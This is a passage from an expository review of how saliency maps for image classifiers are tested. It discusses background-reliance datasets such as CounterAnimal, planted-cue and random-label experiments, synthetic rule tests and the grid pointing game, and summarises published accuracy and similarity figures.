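Birds pasted onto new backgrounds look artificial, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used unedited photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. They labelled the background of each photograph by hand, ran one CLIP model on the photographs, and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

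That CLIP model recognised 97.62 per cent of white bears on snow and 70.91 per cent of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.76 per cent against the sky to 41.84 per cent in trees. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the dataset, counts only 125 photographs of white bears on snow and 109 on grass. The margin of error on the 70.91 per cent is therefore between eight and nine points either way, so the drop for bears is real but its size is uncertain.

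The table gives the percentage accuracy across all 45 animals for some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. The names in brackets are the training datasets.

| Model | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION400M), used to select the animals | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (DataComp1B) | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
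| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 |
| ConvNext-L (ImageNet) | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

The first drop is inflated because this model's own errors determined which animals and backgrounds went into the dataset. The other rows are a better guide, and every model in the study did worse on the hard group. CLIP models that were larger or trained on carefully filtered data tended to have smaller drops, but adding more data didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. A dataset built from the errors of an ImageNet network might well reverse the comparison, so the result doesn't show that ImageNet networks use backgrounds less in general.

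Using real photographs also has a drawback. Sagawa and colleagues could paste the same bird onto land and water, but the bears on grass are different bears from those on snow, and may be further away, dirtier or in a different pose. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports gaps consistently above 5 points for the models it examined, and argues that reliance on misleading backgrounds cannot be the only cause of these gaps.

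### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to sort CLIP's errors by cause. For each error on CounterAnimal, they computed a saliency map for CLIP's wrong label, outlined the animal with a segmentation program, and checked whether the map overlapped more with the animal or with the background. By this measure, the background was responsible for 6.23 per cent of errors in the easy group and 7.26 per cent in the hard group. In most of the other errors, CLIP confused similar species, such as by labelling a jaguar "cheetah".

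This result is weaker than it looks because it depends on the saliency maps being faithful. Even a perfectly faithful map can miss the effect of a missing background cue. Suppose CLIP relies on snow to tell white bears from brown ones, and labels a white bear on grass "brown bear" because there is no snow. The map for "brown bear" might well highlight the bear, and the procedure would then attribute the error to the animal. The objection that the bears themselves differ between the groups is still valid, but these percentages don't show how much of the drop that difference explains.

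Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset in which the object is meant to stay the same. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, including a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the edited images than on the originals. Its accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for three. The comparison has no equivalent of Xiao and colleagues' same-class backgrounds, so the 23.78-point drop includes the effect of any damage the editing did to the object or to the realism of the image.

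They tested 18 CLIP and SigLIP models (SigLIP is closely related to CLIP), and the best correctly classified 65.2 per cent of the pictures with new backgrounds. When they also made the objects smaller, its accuracy fell to 39.3 per cent, and the share of errors they attributed to the background using their maps rose from 15.9 to 30.4 per cent. If the maps are accurate, this is a problem for localisation scores. Researchers often restrict those scores to photographs with small boxes, but a small object may make a classifier rely on the surroundings.

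*From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP models on images that contain a misleading cue but not the labelled object. CLIP was misled less than simple linear classifiers were, and larger versions were misled even less. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal for a stricter test than Waterbirds. All the training photographs of one kind of animal have one background, such as snow, and all those of a similar kind have another, such as grass. Most of the test photographs reverse this pairing.

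*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), whose full title includes the claim that recognition "declines monotonically with semantic distance", uses cut-out objects on neutral backgrounds as controls. Some backgrounds are plain black or white, and others are random noise whose coarse patterns are stronger than its fine ones, as in natural photographs. These backgrounds don't suggest any particular label, but they are unusual enough to confuse a classifier themselves.

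These tests leave little doubt that CLIP-type models still use backgrounds. They don't establish how much the newest multimodal assistants do so.

### An object detector that seemed to ignore its surroundings

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) concluded, by contrast, that an object detector seldom used the surroundings. The study collected photographs that object detectors got wrong with high confidence, such as a shark labelled "airplane". To find out why, Lau, Kim and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on 1,000 randomly chosen images with the detector EfficientDet-D4 and measured how much of the attribution for its most confident box lay inside that box. For most classes, more than half of it did.

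This is the mass score applied to the detector's own box instead of an annotator's. It shows what the detector used only if Integrated Gradients is faithful, and the score cannot be used to check that. Even when most of the attribution is inside the box, up to half can lie outside, and a majority inside means little when the box is large. The tests with swapped backgrounds do not rely on these assumptions.

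Lau and colleagues acknowledge that detectors also differ from classifiers because they are trained on the position and size of each object. Even if the result holds for detectors, it doesn't carry over to the classifiers whose maps researchers score against boxes.

Lau and colleagues also ran a background test, which is better evidence than the attribution. Using another detector, Mask R-CNN, they kept only the most confidently detected object in each image and placed it in six new scenes, including a forest, a road and an underwater view. The detector's confidence changed little on average. However, they had chosen scenes in which it found no objects with any confidence, so the new backgrounds were less likely to suggest a competing label than those of Xiao and colleagues. Lau and colleagues did not consider this small effect of the background entirely good, since a detector that used the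 water as evidence might have been less confident that the shark was an airplane.

### From a drop in accuracy to a reference region

It is tempting to take these drops as estimates of how often a box misses the evidence, the share $q$ in the earlier calculation of when a ranking reverses. They are only loosely related to it. Imagine a classifier that answers "wolf" whenever its score reaches 1.0, and two photographs of a wolf in snow:

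| | Score from the animal | Score from the snow | Label after the snow is replaced | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.8 | 0.3 | No longer "wolf" | In the box |
| Second photograph | 1.1 | 1.5 | Still "wolf" | Outside the box |

Replacing the snow changes the label only in the first photograph, although the box around the wolf contains most of the evidence there. In the second, the label stays the same, but a faithful map would be brightest on the snow, outside the box. A drop in accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how often the box is wrong as ground truth. A new background can also add evidence for another label, which lowers accuracy further for a reason unrelated to the original photograph.

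In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a misleading background lowered accuracy by 6 to 22 points, depending on the network and its training. These results suggest that the evidence isn't always in the box, and that no single correction would suit every network. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images with and without each class's misleading cues, and found that the classes with large accuracy gaps tended to be the same from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.69. Anyone scoring maps against boxes could therefore start by leaving out the classes for which models rely most on the background.

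Even a reliable drop in accuracy doesn't provide a better region than the box to score a saliency map against, because accuracy is measured over a whole set of pictures and a saliency map describes only one. If the classifier changes its label for a single photograph when the background changes, the cause could be the snow, the trees or the light, since every background pixel changed at once. Marking the whole background as the correct region would leave out the animal, which the classifier may also have used, just as the box leaves out the surroundings.

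*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) disturbs a smaller region by adding random noise only within a mask that covers a suspected misleading feature. For one background feature of loggerhead turtles, the noise lowered accuracy by 73.8 points for a ResNet-50, 53.8 for CLIP, 35.4 for EfficientNet-B7 and 30.8 for a vision transformer. The test shows that the masked region matters, but someone has to choose the region first, and the result doesn't rank the pixels within it. The four classifiers also depended on the same regions to very different degrees, so a correct reference region would have to differ between them.

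## Experiments with planted background cues

To check whether a saliency map marks the right pixels in a single photograph, researchers need to know what evidence the classifier uses. They can control this by adding a cue to the training photographs, such as a particular background or a small tag, and training a classifier to rely on it. The region containing the cue then replaces the annotator's box as the reference. This works only if the classifier does rely on the cue, which has been a problem in several of these experiments.

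### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, designed a test that doesn't require knowing exactly what a classifier uses. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, out of COCO photographs and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene, with 1,000 pictures per pairing, so the object gave no clue to the scene. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on the same pictures, one to name the object and one to name the scene.

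Removing part of each picture confirmed that the two networks used different evidence. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and guessing would score 10%.

| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |

For a picture of a dog in a bamboo forest, a box around the dog is a reasonable reference region for the object classifier and a bad one for the scene classifier. Yang and Kim therefore compared the two classifiers' maps. Their model contrast score is

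$$\text{MCS} = G(\text{object classifier}) - G(\text{scene classifier}),$$

where $G$ is the average saliency in the object's region, on maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, over pictures that the classifier labels correctly. A method that merely outlines the dog draws the same map for both classifiers and scores 0, although it would do very well against a box.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene classifier. Because this classifier was slightly more accurate without the pasted objects, Yang and Kim reasoned that the dog matters less to it than the bamboo the dog covers. The rate is the share of pictures in which the region gets less saliency with the dog than with the bamboo. Randomly chosen regions give about 50 per cent. Removing the object raised the classifier's confidence in most pictures but not all, so a perfect method might not reach 100 per cent.

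The input independence rate uses a patch made from a picture of a dog, with its pixels adjusted until pasting it in left the classifier's output almost unchanged. The patch still looked like a dog. The rate is the share of pictures in which adding the patch changes the region's average saliency by less than 10 per cent. This score is the least convincing of the three because parts of the patch may push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, and a map that shows only positive saliency could then correctly highlight some of them.

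Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. The plain gradient did well on the two rates but had a low contrast score, so which method is best depends partly on the score used. Most of the other methods gave the region much more saliency in over 80 per cent of pictures when the adjusted dog was placed there, even though that dog hardly affected the output. Guided backpropagation kept showing the dog's edges whatever the classifier had learned.

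Yang and Kim also varied how useful the cue was. They trained ten scene classifiers, pasting dogs into every picture of some scene types and none of the others. A dog is a strong clue to "bamboo forest" if dogs appear only there, but no clue if they appear in all ten scene types. The classifier that had seen dogs only in bamboo forests identified that scene correctly 97 per cent of the time when dogs were present and 78 per cent when they were not. For the classifier that had seen dogs everywhere, the figures were 95 and 93 per cent. Grad-CAM's saliency on the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's importance, while the other saliency methods changed much less. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) followed it slightly better still. It draws no map but measures how sensitive a classifier is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures.

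### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, went further and specified what a correct map should look like. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog on a bamboo forest, and trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network was still right 97 per cent of the time when shown only the backgrounds, so they concluded that it had learned those instead of the animals.

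They compared the maps with two reference masks. The plain mask puts all the saliency on the background and none on the animal. The weighted mask multiplies the plain mask by the map that the same saliency method produced for the background alone, without the animal. To measure agreement they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. These are the averages over 190 pictures for some of the 15 methods:

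| Method | Plain mask | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

On the weighted mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, while a map of random noise scored almost exactly 0. Adebayo and colleagues took this as evidence that the methods detect the classifier's reliance on the background.

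That conclusion is too generous, because the weighted mask is made from the saliency method's own output. A high score means that adding an animal in front of the background hardly changes the background's map. A method that traced the bamboo stems without using the classifier would also score high. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82, although the same study found that its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the higher layers of another network. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, had the best score on the weighted mask and the second worst on the plain one. Its maps are probably dark almost everywhere, which would make any two of them look alike.

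#### Would people reject the classifier?

The same study asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 per cent of them reported some experience with machine learning. The classifiers in this part were different ones, ResNet-50 networks that sorted dogs into ten breeds. The flawed network had learned from pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for the beagle. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and the saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely") whether the classifier was ready for sale. The average ratings were:

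| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the flawed classifier lower than the sound one, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher. For each kind of map, most participants said that the flawed classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected. So they noticed the problem, but many did not treat it as a reason to reject the classifier.

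Participants rejected a classifier trained on random labels much more firmly, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and most cited its wrong predictions as the reason. The classifier that relied on backgrounds presumably named most breeds correctly, since the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures. Most students in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf experiment rejected the classifier, but they had seen two wrong predictions as well as the maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise the breeds themselves, and might behave differently on a task they know nothing about.

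### Why the background was not the only evidence

Yilun Zhou (not the Zhou of the CAM paper), Booth and colleagues checked the bird and dog pictures again in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They found that a classifier trained on these pictures was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone, and on both together. The 97 per cent accuracy on empty backgrounds had shown that the background was enough for the classifier, but not that the classifier ignored the animals. A faithful map might therefore highlight the dog as well as the bamboo, and scoring it against the plain mask would count the dog as a mistake.

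They also object that a map covering the background and leaving a clean dog-shaped hole contains the outline of a dog. The classifier may be using that outline, so such a map does not prove that the animal played no part.

Zhou and colleagues extended the criticism to Yang and Kim, arguing that when dogs appear only in bamboo forests, a scene classifier could rely on the bamboo alone, so the dog should not necessarily receive much saliency. They add that objects on plain grey are so unlike the training pictures that a failure on them is hard to interpret. These points apply less to the main comparison between the object and scene classifiers, where every object appears equally often in every scene and so carries no information about it. The scene classifier's high accuracy on scenes without objects confirms that it does not need them. For the dogs in bamboo forests, the drop from 97 to 78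 per cent suggests that the classifier used the dog in some pictures, but also shows that it did not need the dog in most.

### Random labels and a new cue

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is to make the original contents of the photographs useless before planting anything. With two classes, such as two similar species of tern, it works as follows:

1. Go through the photographs and keep each label with probability $r$, or otherwise switch it to the other species. With $r = 0.5$ the new labels are coin flips, and nothing about the birds or their surroundings predicts them.
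2. Plant a cue according to the new labels. For example, add a watermark to every photograph now labelled positive and leave the negative ones as they are.
3. Train a classifier on the altered photographs and test it on others altered in the same way. Without the cue, its expected accuracy can be no higher than $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50 per cent for coin flips. Any higher accuracy must come from the cue.
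4. Mark every pixel that any version of the planting could have changed. This union of regions, called the joint effective region, is the reference region.
5. Compute the share of the map's saliency that lies in it:

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$ and $F$ is the joint effective region. This is the mass score, except that negative saliency counts too.

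A classifier could beat the limit in the third step by luck, but it is very unlikely to do so by much. On a test set of 200 photographs with labels assigned by coin flip, a classifier that doesn't use the cue has less than a 1 in $10^{43}$ chance of getting at least 190 right.

#### The missing watermark

The union in the fourth step matters because a classifier can use the absence of a cue. Suppose positive photographs have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones have it along the bottom. A classifier could use only the top edge and output "negative" whenever that edge has no watermark. For a negative photograph, a faithful map of this classifier is bright along the empty top edge. The map scores 0 against the bottom edge alone, where the watermark is, but 1 against the union of both edges.

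The same thing can happen with natural backgrounds. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier labeled a picture "husky" when there was no snow or light background at the bottom. For a husky on grass, it therefore relied on the grass where snow might have been. A box around the husky leaves out most of that area, and the picture has no snow to mark as the reference region.

#### What the maps found

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each bird species from Flickr and trained ResNet-34 networks from scratch. They used five kinds of planted cue:

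- blurred edges around the picture
- a darkened centre
- a vertical stripe with shifted colours
- a vertical stripe with random noise
- a watermark reading "IMG" followed by four random digits.

Of 100 networks trained on coin-flip labels, 70 reached a test accuracy above 95 per cent, and the researchers computed saliency maps for those. Almost all of the saliency should have been in the joint effective region, whatever its size, but none of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed it there. SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the pixels by a rule from game theory, did best, with an average of 69 per cent of its saliency in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image.

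A uniform map would have placed 40 per cent of its saliency inside the cue region. By these averages, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much saliency as one outside, so SHAP responded to the cue. But 31 per cent of its saliency lay on pixels that contained no information about the label. On an ordinary photograph, a user who saw nearly a third of the saliency on the bird couldn't tell that the classifier didn't need the bird.

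Some of that 31 per cent may be correct, though. The accuracy test checks only the classifier's labels, while a saliency map describes its score. If the watermark shifts the score by 3 points and details of the bird shift it by up to 1 point, the label always follows the watermark, but a faithful map would still put some saliency on the bird. The bird is of little use for predicting coin-flip labels in training, so its effect on the score is probably small, but the accuracy test does not measure it.

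The methods usually detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts "negative" by default unless it finds the watermark. They add that a masking method such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but cannot easily create one. A saliency map for a picture classified as negative may therefore mislead people about why the network made that prediction.

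In other runs, the researchers followed the networks through training. As a network's accuracy on coin-flip labels rises, it must be relying more on the cue, so the saliency share should rise too. The share rose clearly only for SHAP with the watermark. For most other combinations of method and cue, the trend was weak or erratic. The researchers also varied how visible the cues were without changing their regions. SHAP found larger watermarks more easily, but there was no other consistent pattern. Even SHAP's success is of limited use, because people need saliency maps most for cues they cannot easily see.

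#### When the old features still help

With $r$ above 0.5, the birds regain some value as evidence, and a classifier may use both the bird and the planted cue. No single share is then correct, but Zhou and colleagues derive a range from the Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP. It credits the cue with its average contribution to accuracy, taken with and without the rest of the picture. For a classifier that is always right, accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the cue, 1 with everything, and at most $r$ with only the rest of the picture. The cue's credit is therefore

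$$v(\text{cue}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - r).$$

The total credit is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the cue's share is at least $1.5 - r$. This lower bound is 1 when the labels are assigned by coin flip. If no labels are changed, the share can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

The birds on sky and dogs on bamboo are examples of the last case, because their labels were never randomised. Under this rule, a correct map could place up to half of its saliency on the animal, whereas under the plain mask it could place none there. The Shapley value is only one convention for dividing credit, but any other would face the same problem, because the animal and the background are each enough to predict the label.

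The researchers varied $r$ in 120 further runs. As expected, SHAP assigned a smaller share to the watermark as the birds became more informative. The gradient stayed near the predicted range only for pictures that contained the watermark. For the other kinds of cue, even SHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values, did not follow the range.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

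In all of these experiments the researchers knew which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know the cue. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of a single class. The pictures were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

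They tested how much each classifier relied on the cue. They took pictures without the cue that the classifier had assigned to another class, added the cue, and measured how often the answer changed to the cue's class. They considered a classifier flawed if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class. This is better evidence than accuracy on backgrounds alone, because it shows the cue overriding everything else in the picture. It still doesn't show that the classifier ignores the dog when the dog and the cue indicate the same class.

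The table gives the average SSIM for the dog photographs with the tag. The tag-only reference is bright on the tag and black elsewhere.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed classifier and the tag-only reference | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Sound classifier and the tag-only reference | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
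| Flawed and sound classifiers, pictures with the tag | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Flawed and sound classifiers, pictures without the tag | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

A classifier that ignored the tag produced maps that resembled the tag-only reference almost as closely as those in the top row, and with the gradient method even more closely. A highlighted tag therefore did not show that the classifier used it. Some of the similarity may come from the dark areas, because the reference is black almost everywhere. The two kinds of classifier were easier to tell apart on the hand X-rays (0.67 against 0.46 for Integrated Gradients).

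The blurred background was harder to find. On the dog photographs, the similarity between the flawed classifiers' maps and the correct reference was only 0.29 to 0.35. The figures for hand X-rays are less certain, because the study's appendix gives two values, 0.21 and 0.70, for what seems to be the same measurement of gradient maps.

The bottom row represents a user who has only pictures without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps of such pictures do not reveal the flaw. Even a perfectly faithful map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. The numbers are hard to interpret. A similarity of about 0.4 means that the maps of the two classifiers differ a good deal, but the maps of separately trained networks may differ anyway, and a user would not normally have a sound classifier for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares flawed and sound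 classifiers, is more optimistic. It proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation, and its full title states that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

Saliency maps did uncover a real, unsuspected shortcut in Lapuschkin and colleagues' work, a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse pictures. Because the tag was so frequent, anyone who looked through enough maps would come across it. The problem that Adebayo and colleagues describe is worst when the pictures the user happens to inspect don't contain the cue, or when the cue, like blur, has no obvious location.

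They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some were told about possible misleading cues and others were not. They rated dog-breed classifiers for deployment on the same five-point scale as in 2020, this time with a comparison group that saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings of the flawed classifiers:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told |
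|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

People rejected the flawed classifiers only when they had been told what to look for and saw TCAV's results. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which indicates more doubt but not rejection. The warning also lowered the median rating of the sound classifiers from 4 to 3, both among people who saw TCAV's results and among those who saw only the predictions. Among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, the median for the sound classifiers was 4 with or without the warning.

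### From planted cues to natural shortcuts

Unlike most planted cues, snow has no sharp edges. It surrounds the wolf, shows between its legs and brightens its fur with reflected light. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that heatmaps make it hard to judge the importance of concepts that overlap, such as the texture of the background and a colour cast over the whole image. For these it recommends applying SpRAy, the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to group maps, to the deeper layers of the network, where such concepts are easier to separate. An outline drawn on the photograph can't separate them, so a test that scores maps against a planted region can't cover shortcuts of this kind.

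Planted cues also tend to be conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that saliency methods respond more to how much a structure stands out visually than to how informative it is, and warns that conspicuous planted structures may inflate the methods' scores. The earlier results fit this account. Saliency maps highlighted the tags even for classifiers that ignored them, and highlighted the dog patches although these hardly changed the output. A method could therefore find every planted watermark and still miss featureless snow that determines the label.

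The experimenters may not fully control what the classifier learns either. *Attri-Net* (2024), which introduces a classifier designed to explain itself, added the text "CXR-ROOM1" only to chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. The text showed clearly in the classifier's overall explanation for that condition, and faintly in the one for edema, a build-up of fluid, probably because the two conditions often occur together. Ground truth that marked the text only for enlarged heart would have made its faint appearance under edema count as an error in the explanation.

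Randomising the labels lets researchers know which evidence the classifier uses, but it produces a classifier unlike those in ordinary use. A wolf classifier trained on real photographs can use the ears, the snow and the trees together, in proportions that nobody knows. Tests with randomised labels show how well a saliency method finds one isolated cue, but not what those proportions are or how often the evidence lies outside the box. Yang and Kim accept that a method that does well on their pictures may not do well on real ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too.

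Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen saliency method before using it on the classifier they care about. To do this, developers train other classifiers that are certain to rely on known cues, and check that the method finds those cues. The test will be more relevant if the planted cue resembles the suspected shortcut. A developer worried about snow would learn more from planting a pale, blurry ground behind the animals than from planting a watermark.

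## Synthetic tests in which the location of the evidence is known

Each planted cue gave the classifier one region to rely on, but a real classifier may combine several. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that labels a photograph "baseball bat". An annotator would draw a box around the bat, but the network may use a hitter and a glove to predict the label. A correct map would highlight the hitter and the glove, not the bat. To test whether saliency methods can reveal such rules, Kim and colleagues made images simple enough that they could verify which rule a network had learned.

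### Letters and squares

Each image has a black background of 64 by 64 pixels and up to three white objects in random positions. A letter, A or B, stands for the bat, a 10 by 10 square for the glove, and a 4 by 4 square for the hitter. An image can have an A, a B or no letter, and each square can be present or absent, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups of images.

Kim and colleagues labelled the groups by seven rules and trained a network for each rule. The first two rules are simple because the label depends on one object, while the other five are complex.

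| Rule | The label is positive if |
|---|---|
| Large square | the large square is present |
| Letter | the letter is B |
| Both squares | both squares are present |
| Conditional 1 | with a small square: the large square is present; without one: the letter is B |
| Conditional 2 | with a large square: the small square is present; without one: the letter is B |
| Conditional 3 | with a small square: the letter is B; without one: the large square is present |
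| Conditional 4 | with a large square: the letter is B; without one: the small square is present |

Under the rule "both squares", three of the twelve groups are positive, those with both squares and either no letter, an A or a B. Kim and colleagues trained the network on 36,000 images, half of them positive, and then tested it on new images from every group. It was right on practically all images in ten groups, and on 96.8 and 97.6 per cent of those in the two groups with both squares and a letter. Because some groups differ by only one object, these results show how each object affects the network's answer. Adding a letter almost never changes the answer, but removing either square from a positive image does.

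For a positive image, the reference region is therefore the two squares, and the letter is a distraction. A negative image has no reference region under this rule. The network answers "negative" because a square is missing, so there is no location to mark as the evidence.

To compute the IoU, Kim and colleagues blurred each map and marked its $K$ brightest pixels, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the reference region. If a share $t$ of the marked pixels lies in the region, then

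$$\text{IoU} = \frac{tK}{2K - tK} = \frac{t}{2-t}.$$

They counted an IoU above 0.5 as correct, which requires more than two thirds of the marked pixels to lie on the evidence. This is lenient, as they say. The two squares have 100 and 16 pixels, so a map that marks the whole large square and 16 pixels outside both squares has an IoU of 100/132, or 0.76. Such a map would pass although it leaves out the small square, which is half of the rule.

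Even so, none of the ten saliency methods reached an average IoU of 0.5 under any of the complex rules. Most reached it under the simple rules, although every method failed on some groups. Scores also dropped from simple to complex rules when Kim and colleagues replaced their small network with AlexNet or VGG16.

They also computed the mass score, because IoU can miss an irrelevant object that the map highlights. Suppose a map gives every pixel of the correct object a value of 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object 0.8. The brightest pixels are all on the correct object, so its IoU is 1 and the other object's is 0. In their example, the mass scores were 0.75 and 0.24, which reveals the second object. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT (which traces the difference in output between an image and a baseline image) had average mass scores just above 0.5 under the complex rules. The plain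 gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation scored poorly even under the simple rules.

Irrelevant objects drew saliency away from the relevant one. For instance, when the label depended only on the letter, every method gave the letter a smaller share of the saliency if the large square was also visible. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the study, highlighted essentially every object regardless of which rule the network had learned. A user who had only such a map for the baseball picture could not tell whether the network had used the bat, the glove or both.

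The evidence that the network followed the rules is less convincing for some of the conditional rules. In a few groups the network was right on only 90 to 95 per cent of images, so it didn't always follow the rule that Kim and colleagues used to define the reference region. Also, as with Zhou and colleagues' planted cues, an irrelevant object could shift the score slightly without making the label wrong. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why all ten methods failed.

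### Photographs in a grid

The grid pointing game uses ordinary photographs and ordinary networks. In 2022 Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, examined this test, which they credit to earlier work by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele. It works as follows:

1. Collect photographs that the network classifies with a confidence of at least 99 per cent.
2. Tile four of them, all from different classes, into a 2 by 2 grid and give the grid to the network as one image.
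3. Compute a saliency map for the class of one tile, such as "wolf".
4. Compute the map's mass score with that tile as the reference region.

A uniform map scores 0.25. The test needs no annotator, and it avoids the main fault of the bounding box. The snow behind the wolf lies in the same tile as the wolf, so a map that correctly shows that the classifier relies on that snow gets the full score. A method that only outlines prominent objects scores badly because it highlights all four animals.

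A network can still draw on the other tiles, because its last layers compute a score for "wolf" at every position in the grid and average these scores. High confidence in "husky" for another tile means only that "husky" scores much higher there than "wolf". Suppose the husky tile scores 13 for "husky" and 8 for "wolf", with all other labels much lower. The network's confidence in "husky" is then above 99 per cent, and the photograph qualifies for the test. If the wolf tile scores 12 for "wolf" and the other two tiles score 0, 40 per cent of the evidence for "wolf" comes from the husky tile, so a faithful map would score 0.60.

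Rao and colleagues give such an example, a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. When they covered parts of the grid, the score for the first dog's breed depended on both dogs, presumably because the breeds look alike. The grid pointing game counts any attribution to the second dog as an error in the map. The same could happen with two photographs that contain snow if the classifier relies on snow.

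#### Cutting the connections

To rule this out, Rao and colleagues changed the network. They passed each tile through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own copy of the final classification step, which averages over that tile alone. No pixel in the other three tiles can affect the "wolf" score of the first, so any saliency in those tiles must be wrong. They call this test DiFull, for "fully disconnected". In a milder version, DiPart, the convolutional layers still process the whole grid and only the final averaging is separate, so pixels near the border of a neighbouring tile can have some influence.

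They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. Both would count as evidence in an ordinary network, but in the disconnected one only the top left photograph affects the score they explain. A method that highlights anything resembling a wolf will mark both.

Grad-CAM located the right tile well in the grid pointing game but did worse on DiFull. It averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight for each feature grid, then applies that weight everywhere, including in tiles where the gradient is zero. Layer-CAM avoided this problem by keeping a separate weight for each position.

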